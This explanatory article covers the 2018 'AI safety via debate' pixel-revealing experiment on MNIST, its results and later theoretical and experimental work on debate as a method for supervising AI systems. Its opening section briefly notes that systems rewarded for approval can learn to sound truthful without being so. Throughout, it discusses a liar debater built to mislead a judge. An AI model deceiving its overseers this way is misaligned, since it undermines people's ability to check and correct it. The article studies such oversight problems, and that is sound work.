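# Pixel-revealing debate on image classification: the 2018 MNIST experiment and its successors

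## What is a pixel-revealing debate, and what was it meant to test?

In a pixel-revealing debate, two players can see a picture that is hidden from a judge. One player argues for what the picture really shows and the other for something false. They argue only by taking turns uncovering single pixels, and the judge decides between them based on those few pixels. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, introduced the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018), with handwritten digits as the pictures and computer programs in all three roles. Most of their paper is theory and thought experiment. The digit game was its one formal experiment, a small first test of a much larger proposal about how people might supervise AI systems that know or understand more than they do.

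### The problem and the proposal

How people can supervise an AI system depends on how hard the task is. For easy tasks, a person can show the system what to do, for instance by labelling photographs, and the system learns to imitate them. Other tasks are too hard to demonstrate, but most people can recognise success. For example, few people could control the joints of an unfamiliar robot to make it do a backflip, but anyone can watch an attempt and judge whether it worked. Training can then reward the attempts that people approve of.

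People sometimes cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, because the answer may be too technical or contain a flaw too subtle to notice. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that rewarding systems for answers people approve of will then produce systems that sound truthful without necessarily being so. A second system could help by looking for flaws in the first one's answers, but its criticisms may also be wrong in ways that people cannot see, and so may any criticism of those criticisms.

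Debate carries this regress through to its end. In the simplest version, which Irving and colleagues set out in five steps, two AI agents compete for the approval of a human judge:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent wins.
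5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The game is a training method. Once the agents have learned to play it well, a user can stop after the second step and take the answer without going through the arguments.

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim is true, an agent that lies gives its opponent a chance to win by refuting it, so an agent that cares only about winning does best by telling the truth. They hope that honesty is then the stable outcome of training, meaning that at every equilibrium of the game both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They do not prove the central claim but treat it as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings,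 and the pixel game was the first setting in which they measured anything.

The running example in "AI safety via debate" has two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any of the first three statements might have chosen wrongly, so the debate continues until neither agent can add anything that would change the judge's mind. The agents don't list everything relevant to the choice, such as the quality of the beaches. Alice may not switch from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, because giving up Alaska in effect concedes that Bali was a sufficient answer to it.

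Such a narrow exchange can inform a judge about an argument far too large to show in full. The full reason for an answer is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, but if both agents always pick their strongest reply, the single path they trace is evidence about how the whole tree would come out. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a single Go move can learn which of two players is probably stronger by watching one game to the end and counting the score. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. Given optimal play, a debate lets a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks settle any question in the class PSPACE, which covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, whereas checking one agent's answer directly reaches only the class NP.

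### From arguments to pixels

The obvious experiment would have been a debate in English between two machines more capable than their judge. But in 2018 language models could not argue. Dialogue systems were far from human performance, and researchers struggled even to evaluate them. Better language models would not have been enough, because debate is meant for systems that surpass their human judges, and the systems of the time were mostly weaker than people.

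Irving and colleagues got around the second obstacle by giving the agents information that the judge lacks and limiting how much of it they can pass on. In their phrase, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". Using pictures removed the first obstacle, since an agent can make its case by revealing part of a picture instead of using words. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), the OpenAI blog post that accompanied the paper, the full image stands for information on a scale beyond human grasp, and each revealed pixel stands for one point in a discussion. The judge, who must decide from a handful of pixels, stands for a person who can follow a few arguments but cannot search through all possible arguments.

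An agent chooses which pixel to uncover but cannot alter it, a rule with no counterpart in ordinary argument. Whatever the judge sees is therefore true, though a dishonest agent can still make a false claim about the whole picture and choose pixels that mislead. Irving and colleagues think some guarantee of this kind is necessary when the agents know things the judge does not. They give the example that two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers it.

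The pixel game tests debate only with a judge who cannot see the whole image, which is different from a judge who cannot understand it. Later experiments still hid information from the judge, even after the original reason for doing so no longer applied. Five years later, Michael and colleagues ran debates in natural language about a short story that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The debaters could show the judge brief excerpts that the software certified as verbatim, which served the same purpose as the revealed pixels. More recent experiments have come closer to the original idea. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the judge the whole problem and the whole proposed solution, but the judge is a weaker language model than the one that wrote the solution. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five model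 pairings tested and made no measurable difference in the other two.

### The terms of the experiment

The pictures came from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used for decades to test new methods. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes each image as a 28 by 28 grid of greyscale values, where 0 is black and 255 is white. That makes 784 pixels, most of them black background around the pale strokes of a digit. The ten classes are the digits 0 to 9.

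A classifier is a program that assigns its input to one of a fixed list of classes. MNIST is among the easiest classification tasks when the whole image is visible. In a 2026 follow-up to the pixel experiment, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, an ordinary classifier named 99.24% of the digits correctly, even though the images had a lower resolution than the originals. The debate game is therefore difficult almost entirely because most of the image is hidden from the judge.

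The judge in the 2018 game was a sparse classifier, a model trained to classify images from only a few of their pixels. It gives each class a logit, a raw score that can be converted into a probability. The conversion preserves the order of the scores, so the class with the highest logit also gets the highest probability.

The random-pixel baseline is the judge's accuracy when the visible pixels are chosen at random instead of by debaters. Comparing this baseline with the judge's accuracy after a debate shows whether debate helps the judge. In the 2018 experiment, both the random selection and the debaters were limited to non-black pixels.

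The debaters were a search procedure, not trained neural networks. The procedure had full access to the judge, so it could try any set of pixels and look up the judge's response. Ideally it would find minimax play, in which each side makes its best move against the opponent's best replies. Computing this exactly means working backwards from every possible final position, which quickly becomes impractical because a digit with 150 non-black pixels allows about ten trillion different six-move games. Irving and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which samples many possible continuations of the game, called rollouts. It samples promising moves more often, then plays the move it has explored most. The 2026 follow-up avoided this approximation in some of its experiments by making the game smaller. It divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them, which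 leaves only 58,905 possible views of any one picture.

Consultancy, a term from the later literature, is the one-agent alternative to debate, in which a single agent argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline and had their consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Their human judges were right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. In the pixel setting of *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, the consultant can name any class and chooses all of the visible cells, picking the combination of class and cells that the judge will score highest. Consultancy is also more familiar than debate. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is already in a consultancy. The 2018 experiment had no consultancy condition and compared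 debate only with random pixels.

### A 5 that the liar calls a 6

OpenAI's post illustrates the game with a handwritten 5. Bob, the honest debater, whose job is to argue for the true class, claims that the picture shows a 5. Alice, the liar, whose job is to make the judge choose a false class, claims that it shows a 6. Both make their claims before the first pixel is revealed, and Alice cannot switch to another digit later. This rule, called precommitment, serves the same purpose as the ban on jumping from Alaska to Hawaii.

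Alice's claim that this 5 is a 6 is a sensible lie, because both digits have a similar round curve at the bottom. The two agents take turns until each has uncovered three pixels. Alice uncovers all three of hers on the bottom curve. These pixels are part of the 5, but they could also be part of the bowl of a 6. Bob doesn't dispute them and uncovers pixels in the top right corner, where this 5 has ink and most of the 6s in MNIST have none.

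The judge now has six pixels and compares its logit for 5 with its logit for 6. If these were 3.1 and 1.8 (invented figures), Bob, who claimed 5, would win. He would still win if the judge's logit for 3 were higher than both, since neither player claimed that the picture was a 3. In the game that OpenAI shows, the judge does choose 5, so Alice's curve did not outweigh Bob's corner.

In the debates that Irving and colleagues envision for future AI systems, both agents choose their own answers and neither has to lie. For this experiment, they assigned the roles in advance to make the central claim measurable. If the honest debater beats every lie the liar could have chosen, then honesty is the winning strategy for that picture, and an agent trained to play optimally would have adopted it without being told to. The honest win rate is the share of pictures on which this happens. With six pixels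 and precommitment, it was 88.9% on the MNIST test images, while the same judge, given six random pixels, named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time.

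## How was the 2018 MNIST experiment run, and what did it find?

Both of those percentages depend on the judge, which Irving and colleagues trained before any debate took place and never changed afterwards.

### Training the judge

The judge is a convolutional network, a type of neural network that slides small filters across a picture to detect local patterns such as strokes and corners. Irving and colleagues took its design from an introductory tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and changed only the input. *TensorFlow Layers*, a copy of the tutorial, lists the layers. The network applies 32 filters, each covering a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, and then shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. It then repeats both steps with 64 filters. A layer of 1,024 units combines the results, and a final layer turns them into ten logits, one for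 each digit. The network has roughly 3.3 million adjustable weights, which was small even in 2018.

The tutorial's network receives one greyscale picture, but the judge receives two grids of the same size. One is a mask, with a 1 at each revealed pixel and a 0 everywhere else. The other holds the brightness of each revealed pixel and is also 0 everywhere else. The debaters can't reveal black pixels, so the judge could in principle recover the mask from the brightness values alone. If they could, the mask would be essential for telling revealed black pixels from hidden ones, since both have a brightness of 0.

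In training, the computer picked six nonzero pixels at random from a picture, hid the rest, and adjusted the judge's weights so that it gave the correct digit a higher probability. It drew new pixels each time a picture was reused, so the judge learned from many fragments of each picture. It used Adam, a standard optimisation method, with a learning rate (roughly, the size of each adjustment) of 10⁻⁴. Training ran for 30,000 batches of 128 pictures, or about 3.8 million fragments. The four-pixel game had its own judge, which trained on four random pixels at a time for 50,000 batches.

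Given random pixels from the test images, the six-pixel judge classified 59.4% of the digits correctly and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for random guessing.

Irving and colleagues then stopped training both judges. They argue that training the judges further on the pixels that debaters choose to reveal would be a particularly bad test of debate. Such training needs the true label of every picture being debated, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has the true answer.

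The drawback is that the judge is naive. It learned to classify digits from six random pixels, and it treats six carefully chosen pixels the same way. It also receives no information about who revealed each pixel, in what order, or which digits the debaters are arguing for. It outputs ten logits for the final set of pixels, and a simple rule outside the network uses them to pick the winner.

### Searching for good moves

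Each debater reveals three pixels in the six-pixel game and two in the four-pixel game. Irving and colleagues measured the results separately for games where the honest debater moves first and games where the liar does.

Before making each move, a debater runs 10,000 rollouts. Each rollout ends by running the judge on a complete set of pixels. The outcome updates a record for every move in that rollout, and the next rollout uses the updated record.

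The search needs a rule for choosing which continuation to try next. If it only followed moves that had done well so far, it could miss better ones, and if it tried all moves equally often, it would waste most of its effort on bad ones. Irving and colleagues used a rule called PUCT, in the variant that DeepMind developed for its Go program AlphaGo Zero. At each position the rollout goes to the pixel with the highest value of

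$$Q(a) + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where

- *a* is a pixel that the player could reveal next;
- *Q(a)* is the average result of the rollouts that revealed *a* at this point, from the point of view of the player to move;
- *n(a)* is the number of those rollouts, and *N* is the total of these counts over all the pixels still available;
- *P* is a prior weight for each move, here 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels in the image;
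- *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores, here 1.

The fraction gives a larger bonus to moves that have been tried less often. In an invented example, suppose that a digit has 150 nonzero pixels, that 2,500 rollouts have passed through the current position, and that results run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. One pixel has been tried 99 times, with an average result of 0.60. Its bonus is about 0.003, for a total of 0.603. Another has been tried only 4 times and averages 0.55, but its bonus is 0.067 and its total 0.617, so the search tries it next. If its average is still 0.55 after nine tries, its total will have dropped to about 0.58, and the search will return to the first pixel.

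Irving and colleagues print only the bonus and describe the search as maximising it. They can't have run exactly that, because a search that ignored results would always pick the least-tried pixel. All the pixels would end up with nearly equal counts, and the debaters would play more or less at random. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, give the standard formula, which includes both the results and the bonus, and the program almost certainly used both.

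In AlphaGo Zero, *P* comes from a neural network that has learned which moves tend to be good. Irving and colleagues trained no such network, so *P* is the same for every pixel and gives the search no guidance, though it still affects how the search behaves. Tamassia and Böhmer contrast PUCT with an older rule, UCT, whose bonus omits the prior and equals a constant times the square root of (log *N*)/*n*(*a*). With that constant set to 1, the two pixels in the example would get bonuses of 0.28 and 1.40 instead of 0.003 and 0.067. UCT would therefore keep spreading its rollouts widely long after PUCT had settled on a few promising pixels.

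The search comes closer to perfect play late in the game. If a digit starts with 150 nonzero pixels, 145 remain before the last of six moves, and 10,000 rollouts are more than enough to try each one. With two moves left there are about 21,000 possible endings, and at the start there are trillions, so the search chooses its early moves from a small sample of the possible games.

The debaters search directly on the test images with full access to the judge, so they never have to predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar picture. No trained agent would have this advantage. Irving and colleagues describe the setup as modelling the limit of debate agents that make no generalisation errors. The judge still makes such errors because it was trained on other pictures.

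### Nine games for each picture

With precommitment, the liar can name any of nine false digits. Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each digit and counted the picture as a win for the liar if the liar won any of the nine games.

Because the search makes mistakes, taking the liar's best result from nine games gives the liar an advantage. Suppose that each of the nine lies would lose under perfect play but has a 2% chance of winning because the honest debater's search overlooks something. If these errors are independent, the honest debater would lose about 17% of such pictures, even though honesty would win all of them under perfect play.

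Irving and colleagues reduced this effect by playing three games for each lie, with different random seeds (the starting values for the computer's random choices), and averaging the results. This raised the honest debater's win rate from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four. These changes are small, so the main result does not depend on the correction. Some of the bias probably remains, since the liar still gets the best of nine averages and three games don't remove all the noise.

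Simulating precommitment therefore takes a lot of computation. Each picture requires 54 games, covering nine lies, three seeds and two orders of play. Each game has six moves at 10,000 rollouts per move, which makes about 3.2 million rollouts per picture.

In the version without precommitment, the liar does not name a digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest logit out of all ten, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong.

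### The results

Irving and colleagues report the following percentages for the MNIST test set:

| Pixels | Who moves first | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate, no precommitment | Honest win rate, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest debater | | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | mean of both orders | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest debater | | 67.4% | 87.4% |
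| 6 | liar | | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | mean of both orders | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest win rate is above the random-pixel baseline in every case, even though a liar chose half the pixels. It is higher with six pixels than with four, and much higher with precommitment. It is also higher when the honest debater moves second, because whoever moves last can respond to everything the other has shown.

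The averages over both move orders matter more than the figures for either order alone, because in a real debate nobody would know in advance which agent was honest and so could not arrange for it to move second.

At six pixels with precommitment, the liar wins the remaining 11.1% of games, mostly by claiming that the digit is an 8 or a 9. The liar wins half of the sample games in OpenAI's blog post because Irving and colleagues found the liar's wins more interesting and chose the samples to include more of them.

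### What the numbers compare

The judge's accuracy was 59.4% in the baseline and 88.9% with debate, but the two percentages come from different decision rules. In the baseline, the judge is right only if the true digit has the highest of all ten logits. In a precommitted debate, the true digit only needs a higher logit than the one digit that the liar named, even if a third digit scores higher than both. The usual summary of the experiment is that debate raised the judge's accuracy from the first figure to the second. Irving and colleagues put it this way in their abstract, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from later in 2018, likewise credits the debaters with managing to "boost the accuracy of a sparse classifier".

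This makes a precommitted debate look easier for the honest side. A judge that ignored the pixels and ranked the digits at random would be right 10% of the time in a ten-way choice, but would favor the honest debater over any single named lie 50% of the time.

On the other hand, the honest debater is credited with a picture only if it beats all nine possible lies. Against a liar that named a false digit at random, it would win more than 88.9% of games. If only one of the nine lies worked on each picture the honest debater lost, it would win nearly 99%.

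If the pixels were the same in all nine games, these two differences would cancel and the two rules would always give the same verdict, because a digit that beats nine rivals one at a time also has the highest of the ten logits. The important difference is when the lie is fixed. With random pixels, any false digit can have the highest logit once the pixels are known. In a precommitted debate, the liar has to choose a digit beforehand, so the honest debater can reveal different pixels against different lies.

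A fairer baseline for the precommitted game would therefore reveal random pixels after the liar had looked at the picture and named the false digit most likely to beat the true one. Irving and colleagues don't report such a baseline, but their other figures put limits on it.

With six random pixels, the judge ranks some false digit above the true one 40.6% of the time. A liar that had to name its digit in advance would win at most that often, because it would win only when the judge ranked its digit above the true one. It would also win at least a ninth as often, or 4.5% of the time, because there are nine false digits and the best of them must account for at least a ninth of the errors. The honest debater would therefore win between 59.4% and 95.5% of the time on random pixels. The same reasoning gives a range of 48.2% to 94.2% for four pixels.

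Both extremes are unlikely. The low end would require the judge to mistake each picture for only one false digit, and the high end would require it to mistake each picture for all nine equally often. OpenAI's post describes the errors on random pixels as having no obvious pattern, which suggests that they are spread over several digits and that the fairer baseline is well above 59.4%. But 88.9% and 85.2% both fall inside these ranges, so the published numbers aren't enough to determine how much of the rise came from the debaters' choice of pixels and how much from making the liar commit to a digit before any pixels were revealed.

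In the game without precommitment, the judge chooses among all ten digits, as it does in the baseline. The honest win rate is therefore the judge's accuracy on the debaters' pixels, and can be compared directly with the baseline. Debate raises the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 59.7% with four. These are gains of 15.0 and 11.5 points, against 29.5 and 37.0 in the usual summary.

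The weakest result was for four pixels with the honest debater moving first, where the judge was right 51.0% of the time, only 2.8 points above the baseline. With 10,000 test images, sampling error on each figure is about half a point, so the difference is probably real. But in this version, the honest debater's two pixels did little more than offset the dishonest debater's two.

Irving and colleagues have a good reason for leading with the precommitted figures. They say precommitment is closer to the debates they propose, where an agent may not switch answers, and that they included the other version for illustration. The right measure of how often honesty would win the game as they designed it is 88.9%, while 74.4% is the figure to use when comparing the debaters' pixels with random ones. Neither figure can show whether the debaters' pixels are better than those a single agent would have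 chosen, since the experiment had no such condition.

### Why naming the lie helps the honest debater

Suppose Bob, the honest debater, has one pixel left to reveal in a debate about a 5, and the pixels so far fit a 3, a 5 or a 6 about equally well. Most 5s have a vertical stroke at the upper left, which most 3s lack, and a bar running to the upper right, which most 6s lack. Bob wins by revealing a pixel from the bar if Alice has named 6, or from the vertical stroke if she has named 3.

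Now suppose that Alice hasn't named a digit. If Bob reveals the bar, the picture could still be a 3, and if he reveals the stroke, it could still be a 6. He has only one pixel, so he can't rule out both. Bob could therefore lose this game even though he would win both precommitted games with the same picture, judge and number of pixels.

The difference comes down to the order of the logical quantifiers. Write ℓ for a logit, *j* for a false digit, σ for the honest debater's strategy and τ for the liar's. For honesty to win with precommitment, it must be true that

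$$\forall j\;\exists \sigma_j\;\forall \tau:\quad \ell_{\text{true}} > \ell_j$$

or in words, that for every lie there is some strategy that defeats it, whatever pixels the liar reveals. Without precommitment the condition is

$$\exists \sigma\;\forall \tau\;\forall j:\quad \ell_{\text{true}} > \ell_j$$

so a single strategy has to defeat all nine lies at once. Any strategy that meets the second condition also meets the first, but nine separate strategies, each good against one lie, may not combine into one that is good against all of them. Under perfect play, then, precommitment can never hurt the honest debater. How much it helps depends on the pictures and the judge.

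Irving and colleagues connect this to their argument for why short debates can settle large questions. If a debater declares its claim in advance, its opponent has to answer only that claim, and the debate can leave out arguments about the others. Without that commitment, a liar can adapt its claim to whatever the honest debater has just shown, so a few pixels have to address many more possible claims.

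A liar that names no answer is in effect only a critic, attacking the right answer without defending another. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* uses a similar rule in some of its debates, where the second agent has no answer of its own and tries to lower the judge's score for the first agent's answer. The paper notes that criticism becomes easy when the critic never has to defend an alternative, and that this can leave the judge underconfident in the answer under attack.

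The 2018 results fit this explanation. Precommitment raises the honest debater's win rate by 25.5 percentage points with four pixels and by 14.5 with six. In the four-pixel game, the honest debater reveals only two pixels, so it can rule out fewer rival labels and gains more from facing only one.

Precommitment also helps more when the honest debater moves first, adding 32.8 points with four pixels and 20.0 with six, compared with 18.3 and 8.9 when the liar moves first. If the honest debater moves first, the liar reveals the last pixel. Without precommitment, the liar can use that pixel to support whichever false digit is closest to overtaking the true one, and the honest debater can't reply. A liar that has already named its digit can't switch targets, and the advantage of moving second shrinks from 17.4 points to 2.9 with four pixels, and from 14.1 to 3.0 with six.

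## Why does evidence that cannot be faked help the honest side?

The honest debater has no special powers in the pixel game, so its advantage must come from the picture and how the judge interprets it. It depends on two separate conditions: every revealed pixel is true, and the picture contains stronger evidence for its real class than for any other.

### True pixels and strong pixels

Suppose Alice claims that a hidden 5 is a 6, and Bob claims that it is a 5. Because neither can fake a pixel, what Alice can show depends on what the picture contains. If they could paint pixels instead of uncovering them, each would paint the most convincing version of the digit they claimed. They could paint the same pixels if the picture were blank, so the judge would learn nothing about it and would be no better off than in Irving and colleagues' debate about a coin that nobody uncovers.

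The rule against faking stops both debaters from inventing evidence, but it does not affect which of them has the better evidence to start with, so it does not by itself favour the honest side. If a handwritten 4 has a nearly closed top, most of its pixels also fit a 9, and a liar who claims 9 has plenty of true pixels to choose from.

In OpenAI's blog post, Irving and colleagues offer the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. If so, the judge should learn much more from six pixels when an honest debater and a liar choose three each than when all six are chosen at random.

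The 5 that Alice calls a 6 shows why this is plausible. The image has every part of a 5, but only the parts of a 6 that the two digits share, such as the bottom curve. To do as well as Bob, Alice would need ink at the lower left, where the bowl of a 6 closes, and an ordinary 5 has none there. But the rules don't guarantee Bob's advantage. It depends on the shapes of handwritten digits, and could disappear with other pictures or a judge that weighs pixels badly.

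### A mathematical model of the game

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model that makes both conditions precise. They call it feature debate and based it on the MNIST game. It has the following parts:

- A world *w* is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. In the pixel game, the world is the picture and its features are the brightness values of the pixels. The model allows infinitely many features.
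- A prior distribution π gives the probability of each world before the debate.
- A question is a function *f* that gives every world a number between 0 and 1, and *f*(*w*) is the true answer. For the question "Is this a 5?", *f* is 1 for every picture of a 5 and 0 for every other picture. Ten such questions cover all the digits.
- Both debaters see *w* and, at the same time, choose the answers *a*₁ and *a*₂.
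- A randomly chosen debater starts. The two then take turns revealing one new feature each until both have revealed *N*, so the judge sees 2*N* features in all.

The judge's final belief is the posterior mean, the average of the true answer over all the worlds that match the revealed features:

$$\hat f=\mathbf{E}_\pi\left[\,f \mid \text{revealed features}\,\right]$$

If three quarters of the pictures that share the six revealed pixels are 5s, the judge gives a 0.75 probability that the picture is a 5.

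The payoffs compare this belief with the two answers. Debater 1 receives

$$u_1=|\hat f-a_2|-|\hat f-a_1|$$

and debater 2 receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Suppose, for example, that debater 1 answered 0.9, debater 2 answered 0.3, and the judge ends at 0.7. Debater 1 missed the judge's belief by 0.2 and debater 2 missed it by 0.4, so debater 1 gains 0.2 and debater 2 loses 0.2.

The debaters in this model choose their own answers, whereas Irving and colleagues assigned one debater to lie. This lets Kovařík and Carey ask whether agents that play only to win end up giving the true answer, which is the question that matters for the original proposal. They call a debate truth-promoting if optimal play always leads to the correct answer.

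Kovařík and Carey show that debaters can be kept to true evidence even when they are physically able to lie. Their judge can check the value of one feature per debate. If a debater states a false value, the opponent can point it out, and the judge can check it and penalise the liar. Stating false values is then a losing strategy, so Kovařík and Carey leave it out of their analysis. This works only if the opponent knows the real value and the judge's check is reliable.

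The judge in feature debate is much better than the small network of 2018 because it has the exact probability of every world and calculates from these probabilities without error. But like the network, it treats the revealed features as if nobody had selected them, a weakness Kovařík and Carey gave it deliberately.

### Why it helps to move second

The payoff rule gives the debaters opposite aims. Whoever gave the higher answer wants the judge's belief to rise, or at least never gains from a fall, and the other debater wants the reverse. Only two final beliefs are then possible under perfect play, one for each order of moves. Call the final belief *L* if the debater who pushes upward moves first, and *U* if that debater moves second:

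$$L=\max_{i_1}\min_{i_2}\cdots\max_{i_{2N-1}}\min_{i_{2N}}\hat f\qquad\quad U=\min_{i_1}\max_{i_2}\cdots\min_{i_{2N-1}}\max_{i_{2N}}\hat f$$

Here *i*₁ to *i*₂ₙ are the features in the order the debaters reveal them. *L* is never higher than *U*, so moving second can help a debater but cannot hurt them.

Irving and colleagues use a strategy-stealing argument to show that moving second in the pixel game is at least as good as moving first. Suppose Bob has a plan that wins when he moves first. If he has to move second, he ignores Alice's first pixel and makes the plan's opening move. After Alice's second pixel, he makes the plan's reply to her first one, and he continues in this way, always one pixel behind. If Alice has just revealed the pixel his plan calls for, he reveals any other pixel and treats that one as her move. The judge ends up with a set of pixels that the plan could have produced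 with Bob moving first, so Bob wins. This works because the judge sees only the final set of pixels, not who revealed which. The argument does not work in the other direction, because a plan for moving second may depend on Alice's latest pixel, which Bob wouldn't have seen yet.

Kovařík and Carey's Lemma 8 uses *L* and *U* to identify the best answers. Suppose one debater answers *a* and the opponent answers *b*. Since the order of moves is random, the judge ends at *L* half the time and at *U* half the time, and the first debater's expected payoff is

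$$\tfrac12\big(|L-b|+|U-b|\big)-\tfrac12\big(|L-a|+|U-a|\big)=d(b)-d(a)$$

where *d* is the distance from an answer to the interval between *L* and *U*, and is 0 for answers inside it. (Kovařík and Carey's version of the formula has an extra factor of one half, which makes no difference to the result.) A debater therefore does best by making *d*(*a*) equal to 0. Every answer between *L* and *U* is optimal, and every answer outside is worse.

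In an invented example, the picture is a 5, so the true answer to "Is this a 5?" is 1. Perfect play brings the judge to 0.7 if the debater arguing for 5 moves first and to 0.9 if that debater moves second. The optimal answers run from 0.7 to 0.9, so the worst of them is off by 0.3. A debater who gives the true answer, 1, loses 0.1 on average to an opponent who answers 0.8. Optimal debaters in this model aim for what the judge will end up believing, so their answers are accurate only if true evidence can bring the judge close to the truth whoever moves first.

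The interval also measures how much the order of moves matters. If both answers lie inside it, the debater who moves second gains the difference between them. With answers of 0.7 and 0.9, either debater would gain 0.2 by moving second.

Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large second-mover advantage as a warning sign that a debate is not finding the truth. A large advantage means a wide interval between optimal answers, and the truth can't be close to both ends, so at least one of those answers must be wrong by at least half the interval's width. By this test, the 2018 game looks better with precommitment, which greatly reduced the advantage of moving second. But a small advantage doesn't prove that a debate is accurate, because both move orders can lead to the same wrong answer.

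### When one side can show everything that matters

Debate most reliably favors the truth when a single debater can reveal all the relevant evidence. Kovařík and Carey state in Proposition 9 that a feature debate is truth-promoting if the answer depends on at most *N* features, where *N* is the number each debater may reveal.

Either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features, and once they are visible, the judge's belief equals the true answer, whatever else the opponent shows. The debater who pushes the belief up can therefore keep it from ending below the truth, and the one who pushes it down can keep it from ending above. So *L* and *U* must both equal the truth, and the true answer is the only optimal one.

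In this case, the guarantee that evidence is true is nearly enough for the honest side to win. The honest side doesn't need stronger evidence, because no misleading selection can outweigh a complete set of facts. A naive judge does no harm either, because the debaters have nothing relevant left to hide. Once the answer depends on one more feature, the honest side is no longer guaranteed to win, and Kovařík and Carey construct questions on which debate then fails badly.

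There is also a proven but weaker guarantee when some features matter much more than others. In this variant, a debater reveals a feature's value one binary digit at a time, so the judge may learn that a value lies between 0.5 and 1 before learning that it is 0.75. If each feature can affect the answer only half as much as the one before it, either debater can reveal the most important digits first. The possible error then shrinks quickly as the debate gets longer, even though the judge never sees everything.

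Neither guarantee covers MNIST, because no fixed set of three pixels determines which digit someone has written, and no known ranking makes each pixel half as important as the last. In the 2018 game, the honest debater had to win by showing a small part of the evidence while the liar showed another.

### Adding up independent evidence

Kovařík and Carey give an exact result for incomplete evidence when the pieces are independent. If a picture can only show a 5 or a 6, independence means that among pictures of 5s, knowing one pixel doesn't help you predict any other, and the same is true among pictures of 6s.

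Each pixel then has a fixed weight:

$$\mathrm{ev}_j=\log\frac{P(w_j\mid 5)}{P(w_j\mid 6)}$$

The numerator is the probability of that value at that pixel in a 5, and the denominator is the same probability for a 6. In an invented example, 37% of 5s and 5% of 6s have ink at a certain pixel. Ink there is 7.4 times as likely in a 5, so its weight is the natural logarithm of 7.4, or 2.0. A pixel value that is more common in 6s has a negative weight, and one equally common in both has a weight of 0.

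Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, becomes addition when the judge's belief is expressed as log-odds. Here, log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a 5 to the probability of a 6. Log-odds of 0 mean 50%, and positive values favour the 5. The judge starts at the prior log-odds *p*₀ and adds the weight of each revealed pixel. The 2018 network fits this description in one respect, since the difference between its logits for two digits equals the log-odds it gives one over the other. The honest debater wins a precommitted game when its digit has the higher logit.

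With addition, optimal play is easy to find. No pixel changes the weight of any other, so each debater should reveal the *N* strongest pixels for their own side, whatever the opponent does. Let *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on be the strengths of the pixels that support the truth, from strongest to weakest, and *l*₁, *l*₂ and so on the strengths of those that support the lie. The judge's final log-odds for the truth are

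$$\beta_N=p_0+(h_1+\cdots+h_N)-(l_1+\cdots+l_N)$$

The order of moves does not affect this sum, so *L* and *U* are equal, moving second gives no advantage, and the debaters have exactly one optimal answer.

In an invented example of the formula, 5 and 6 are equally likely at the start, so *p*₀ is 0, and each debater reveals three pixels. Bob's best pixels for the true class are worth 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0, and Alice's best for the lie are worth 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The judge ends at 4.5 − 2.5 = +2.0, which is a probability of 88% for the truth. If the picture has 150 non-black pixels with an average weight of +0.1 in favour of the truth, six random ones would add up to about +0.6, or 65%.

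If Alice's three best pixels totalled 5.0 instead of 2.5 and no other pixel changed, the judge's total would be −0.5 and the liar would win. All 150 pixels together would still strongly favour the truth, at +12.5 instead of +15.

| Pixels that the judge sees | Log-odds for the truth | Judge's belief in the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Six random pixels, original picture | about +0.6 | about 65% |
| Best three from each side, original picture | +2.0 | 88% |
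| Six random pixels, stronger lie | about +0.5 | about 62% |
| Best three from each side, stronger lie | −0.5 | 38% |
| All 150 pixels, stronger lie | +12.5 | almost 100% |

Random pixels give the judge a small sample of all the evidence in the picture, while debaters pick out the strongest pixels for each side. Debate therefore beats random pixels when the few strongest pixels for the truth outweigh the few strongest for the lie by enough, and it can do worse when they don't. The total evidence for each side hardly affects the debate's result. In the second picture, the truth has a large lead, but it is spread thinly over many pixels, and Bob can't show it in three moves.

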